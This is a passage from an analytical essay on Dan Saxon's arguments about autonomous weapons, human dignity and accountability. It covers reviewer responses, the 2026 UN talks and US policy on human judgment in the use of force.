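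The prosecutor might turn next to superior responsibility. For a military commander at the International Criminal Court, the prosecutor must establish that:

- the commander had effective control over subordinates who committed a crime;
- the commander knew of the crime or should have known;
- the commander failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish it;
- the crime resulted from a failure to exercise proper control.

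The "should have known" standard covers negligence, but superior responsibility applies only when a subordinate has committed a crime. A drone cannot commit a crime or serve a sentence, so a careless commander whose human subordinates committed no crime is not liable under the doctrine. Alessandra Spadaro raises this objection in *A Weapon is No Subordinate* (2023), but argues that the doctrine still helps to define how closely superiors must supervise to prevent war crimes.

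A co-active design would give the court a human decision to examine. If an officer had looked at the images of the bus and approved the attack, a prosecutor could ask what the officer saw and whether the mistake was reasonable. Saxon expects such designs to reduce crimes and increase accountability for those that occur. They could also make the officer a convenient defendant, particularly one who had only a few seconds to check a machine that was nearly always right. Saxon's argument offers the officer some protection, because he thinks the dignity of the accused limits how far courts may extend criminal liability.

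None of this would work unless the court had records of what the sensors detected, how the software classified the bus, what appeared on the officer's screen and how long the officer had to respond. In his chapter on the law of war, Saxon asks for complete records of every legal review and every modification of a weapon. Those could show that the army knew about a fault before the attack, but the court would need a log of the drone's decisions to establish what happened during it.

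### States and manufacturers

Saxon considers prosecutions a poor strategy on their own, since they begin after people have died. He therefore wants states and arms manufacturers to answer for harm even when fault is hard to establish. He proposes in the dissertation's conclusion that international courts and arbitrators borrow three principles from environmental law.

The first is prevention, which requires states to take reasonable care to stop harm they can foresee. For the drone, that would mean testing it on buses as well as launchers and correcting known errors before use. Under the principle of precaution, states may not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to delay protective measures when the possible damage is serious. A state that did not know how the drone would behave near schools would have to keep it away from them until it found out. The "polluter pays" principle makes those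 who cause damage pay for it, so the state or the manufacturer would compensate the families without anyone having to prove that a commander was guilty.

Compensation of this kind would fill a gap. But the law of war accepts some civilian deaths as lawful, whereas "polluter pays" bases liability on the damage itself. Courts would have to decide whether families should receive money only after a malfunction or also after a proportionate strike. Claims against manufacturers would be harder to enforce, because international law mostly binds states, and national courts would probably have to handle them. A rich state might also pay and carry on as before. In his criminal law chapter, Saxon argues that financial penalties alone cannot redress grave crimes.

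Saxon goes further in the propositions attached to the dissertation. According to Saxon, existing law already obliges states to ensure that people and machines work together wherever complex values are at stake. Yet he also writes in his conclusion that the law on designing and using these weapons lags behind the technology and has gaps. His analysis of the law of war fits the second statement better. The targeting rules require a lawful result and assume that people will make the decisions, but they do not expressly forbid a capable machine to make them. His recommendations are more persuasive as proposals for new rules and policies:

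- Weapons designers should build autonomous weapons so that people can make the judgments that involve competing values.
- Armed forces should not field fully autonomous weapons, and commanders should understand the systems they use and decide on proportionality and precautions themselves.
- Government lawyers who review new weapons should start at the design stage, insist on co-active designs and keep complete records.
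- Legislatures should regulate police use of autonomous weapons after a public debate, and require co-active designs by law.
- International courts and arbitrators should apply the three environmental principles by analogy when fault is hard to establish.
- States and manufacturers should develop standards of due diligence that make accidents less likely and limit the harm when they happen.

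## How reviewers and other scholars have responded

*Fighting Machines* appears to have had only one independent review, by Anna-Katharina Ferl in *Ethics & International Affairs*. Ferl was a doctoral researcher at the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt who worked on autonomous weapons and arms control. Cambridge University Press published the review online on 22 December 2022, about a year after the book came out. A single review cannot show what scholars in general think of the book or how they have used it.

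Two law professors also praised the book in endorsements, which the Australian bookseller Abbey's reproduces. David Luban of Georgetown calls it "the best book I know on the law and morality of autonomous weapons systems", and Sarah Knuckey of Columbia calls it essential reading. Tracy Kellmer, who worked in Penn Press' marketing department, recommended it in the publisher's *Franklin's Faves*. Praise of this kind is poor evidence of quality, since publishers collect endorsements to sell books and don't print unfavourable ones.

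Luban's endorsement is still a useful reading of the argument, and it puts speed first. He writes that weapons will soon be too fast and complex for people to keep up with, and that the resulting loss of responsibility will damage fighters' dignity and capacity for empathy. Ferl quotes a similar passage from the book, in which Saxon predicts "the de facto absence of 'reason' for lethal force". Saxon therefore kept the dissertation's speed argument in the book, although the publisher's description emphasizes delegation more.

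### Ferl's review

Ferl most values the book's range. Academics and diplomats mostly discuss autonomous weapons in terms of humanitarian law, and she credits Saxon with showing what they miss. For example, a state that lets its police use these weapons will need domestic legislation, which a treaty on warfare would not provide. She also welcomes his attention to arms manufacturers and thinks the book will particularly help scholars who are not lawyers.

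According to Ferl's summary, Saxon argues in the book that accountability requires the design to include a way to record operating decisions. This fills a gap in the dissertation's proposals on record-keeping.

Ferl is less persuaded by Saxon's choice "between different dignities", in which he weighs the lives that machines might save now against people's lasting moral agency. She sees the dignity of targets and the dignity of operators as two aspects of the same thing, so people don't necessarily have to choose between them. She also distrusts the promise of accuracy on which the choice depends. She argues that accuracy is a technical solution to the political problem of how people come to count as legitimate targets. An accurate missile can still hit a man who should never have been on the target list.

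Saxon has a partial answer. He agreed in the dissertation that killing by autonomous weapons violates the victim's dignity, and he counted surviving victims among those who suffer when nobody reasons about an attack. He could add that the two kinds of dignity may depend on each other and still conflict. An officer who approves a strike without thinking fails both the target and himself, so here Ferl is right that the interests coincide. But they conflict if a machine would kill fewer bystanders than the officer, because then someone has to decide whether keeping the officer's judgment is worth the extra deaths. Better technology could overcome Ferl's doubt that machines will be so accurate, but not her political point, because sensors cannot determine who ought to be a target.

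Her main example of the connection between operators and targets is flawed data. She writes that armed forces increasingly rely on data with gender and racial biases, which violates both the dignity of the victims and the moral agency of operators who blindly follow the algorithm. Suppose analysts have routinely recorded young men near a known fighter as fighters themselves. Software trained on those records will identify farm labourers as fighters, and the officer who approves the strike will kill them because of a prejudice nobody examined.

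Bad data can also mislead people who are still in charge. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a news report from June 2026, describes how American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school in Iran that their data, reportedly out of date, listed as a military facility. Having people in the chain of command did not prevent the mistake. However, outdated data is a different fault from the biases Ferl has in mind, and NOTUS does not report that an autonomous weapon carried out the attack.

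Saxon would probably answer that a co-active design gives the officer the evidence as well as the machine's conclusion. That would help if the officer could see a playground in the images. It would help less against a bias the officer shares, or one that becomes visible only across hundreds of strikes. Having lawyers review the software before deployment, as Saxon wants, is a better safeguard against such biases. But his division of labour makes the problem worse, because it leaves much of the identification of people to machines. To meet Ferl's objection, he would have to ask officers to question the identification too.

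Ferl also thinks Saxon credits soldiers with moral judgment they don't always show. Saxon begins the book's third chapter with Karl Marlantes, a Vietnam veteran who has written about the morality of killing in war. Ferl accepts Marlantes as a good example of moral agency, but asks whether Saxon would still see moral agency and humanity in the men who committed atrocities in the same war.

On a Kantian view, people who choose to do wrong are still moral agents, because a moral agent is someone who can reason about right and wrong and answer for the result. At My Lai in 1968, American soldiers murdered hundreds of Vietnamese villagers, and Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, landed to protect some of the survivors. The murderers were moral agents just as Thompson was. Otherwise, it would make no sense to prosecute them. Saxon's chapter on criminal law depends on the same idea.

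Saxon also did not overlook cruelty in his dissertation, where he used a long account of it against Asaro's claim about moral growth. If he cut much of this from the book, he removed his best evidence against Ferl's complaint. But this reply to Ferl defends only Saxon's account of dignity. It gives no reason to prefer a soldier who may abuse his judgment to a machine that can fire only at people carrying weapons, which would have been safer for the villagers of My Lai.

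Ferl's last objection is about policy. She notes that governments, especially those of Britain and the United States, were already adopting the idea of human-machine teams, so Saxon's remedy is close to what two leading military powers already wanted. She calls it only one way of handling autonomous weapons. She argues that if lawmakers considered the dignity of targets as well as operators, preventive international regulation "might become more imperative".

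Saxon could accept this without giving up much, because a treaty could require co-active designs. He may even need such a treaty, because a weapon that waits for an officer is slower than one that does not, and an army that adopts the design alone risks losing to an enemy that refuses it. A treaty would reduce that risk if states could check one another's compliance. This would be difficult, since an inspector cannot tell from the outside of a drone whether its software waits for approval.

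### Other scholars on dignity

Ferl accepts that dignity is the right starting point. Other scholars disagreed about this before the book appeared, so their work is context for Saxon's argument rather than a response to it.

In *Are Autonomous Weapons Systems a Threat to Human Dignity?* (2016), the German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher warned against stretching the concept of dignity to cover every serious moral objection. He also doubted that a victim's dignity depends much on whether a person or a machine directs the attack. Saxon reached a similar conclusion about victims in his dissertation that year. But Birnbacher's warning also applies to Saxon, who extends dignity to people whom nobody is attacking or humiliating. As the word covers more harms, it becomes less useful to lawyers for deciding which of them the law should forbid.

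Amanda Sharkey's position is milder, since she objects only to relying on dignity alone. She suggests that opponents can also argue that the weapons would endanger civilians or make wars more likely. Saxon partly follows this advice, since his case also includes accountability and existing targeting rules. But his central thesis still relies on dignity alone, because he infers the damage to international law from the damage to dignity.

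The German political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer gave the opposite advice in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons: Put Human Dignity First* (2019). Campaigners for a ban had relied heavily on the claim that machines cannot tell soldiers from civilians. Rosert and Sauer thought this was risky, because engineers might solve the problem and leave the campaign without its main argument. An objection based on dignity would still apply, because even a machine that always hit the right person would reduce that person to data.

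Saxon's 2016 argument has the same advantage, although the book's claim about what machines will never be able to do exposes it to the danger that Rosert and Sauer describe. Rosert and Sauer want a ban and are concerned with the people whom the weapons target, whereas Saxon wants to redesign the weapons and is mainly concerned with their users. Rosert and Sauer's argument is probably better suited to a public campaign, since most people will sympathise more readily with the target of an attack than with the officer who launched it. Saxon's is more likely to interest armed forces, which have their own reasons to care how a weapon affects their officers' judgment.

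### The UN talks in 2026

States had been discussing these weapons for years when Ferl described the international response as slow in 2022, and they still have no treaty. On 21 November 2026, after a week of talks in Geneva, the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to spend two years on "the elaboration of an international instrument". The conference president, Julien Thoni, explained that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, The New Indian Express, 2026).

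The parties decide by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), activists accused Russia and the United States, among others, of blocking stronger language. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed opening negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. The conference did not commit to a binding agreement, although 98 states supported one by the halfway point, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

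Thoni expects it to become clear within the next two years which weapons humanitarian law can forbid and which it can only regulate. Saxon's proposals mostly concern the second group, since he would allow many autonomous weapons and regulate their design. But if the talks deal only with humanitarian law, they will leave out policing, which Ferl thinks the debate overlooks and where Saxon thinks the case against these weapons is particularly strong.

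In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement issued during the conference, the ICRC appealed to states to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force". Saxon had criticised this phrase ten years earlier because states understood it in different ways. Its vagueness has some value in a forum that works by consensus, because governments can endorse the phrase while still arguing about its meaning. Saxon's design requirement would oblige them to say which decisions people must make. It would achieve more if governments accepted it, but each would also find more in it to reject.

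### Human judgment in American policy

The United States kept its own formula, "appropriate levels of human judgment", in the January 2023 version of *DoDD 3000.09*, the Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, treats this as one of three formulas used by Australia's coalition partners.

On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required it to review the text every year. It is unclear whether the department met the deadline. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the whole "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system in its own right. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) favours an update over a complete revision.

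This dispute matters for Saxon's argument because he took his definition of an autonomous weapon from the Pentagon. If the kill chain counted as a weapon, his argument could apply to software that never fires anything. According to NOTUS, AI systems such as Claude and ChatGPT can already help troops identify likely targets. Saxon's 2016 definition would not cover this use, since a person may still approve each strike. But using AI this way could still weaken an officer's judgment as he fears, and flawed data would cause harm when targets are being identified.

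In June 2026 the US Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would require personnel to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment. Operators would also have to be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), they would have to receive adequate monitoring data and be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control. The system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

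Much of this resembles what Saxon recommends, especially the records and the flow of information to the operator. The overlap doesn't show that he influenced the draft, and the committee took most of the wording from a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons. But Saxon wants a person to weigh the competing values before the weapon fires, and an operator who can interrupt a weapon has not necessarily judged the attack. He also warned that supervisors would be unable to follow weapons that act within milliseconds. Under the draft, an officer who failed to press a button in time might bear "ultimate" responsibility for a decision the machine had made.

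A Pentagon official told NOTUS that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that responsibility for using AI lawfully rests with the operator and the chain of command. Saxon would agree about responsibility, but he would want to know what the person in the loop does, since someone who approves the machine's choices without time to examine them exercises little more judgment than someone who is absent. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, who wrote some of the bill's provisions, came closer to his view when she argued that lethal decisions "require a conscience, not just an algorithm".

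The Pentagon is preparing to use more autonomous weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that officials have set deadlines for a new command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed in October. The Senate committee's draft would also create a command for robotics and autonomous systems, responsible for joint training and doctrine. Such a command could give officers the thorough understanding of the weapons that Saxon wants them to have, but it could also speed up deployment before anyone has decided what "appropriate" judgment means.

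The Senate draft's one absolute ban on delegation would forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, no matter how capable the system is or how little time a president has. This kind of rule follows from Saxon's thesis. For other weapons, the committee asks only for appropriate human judgment and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.
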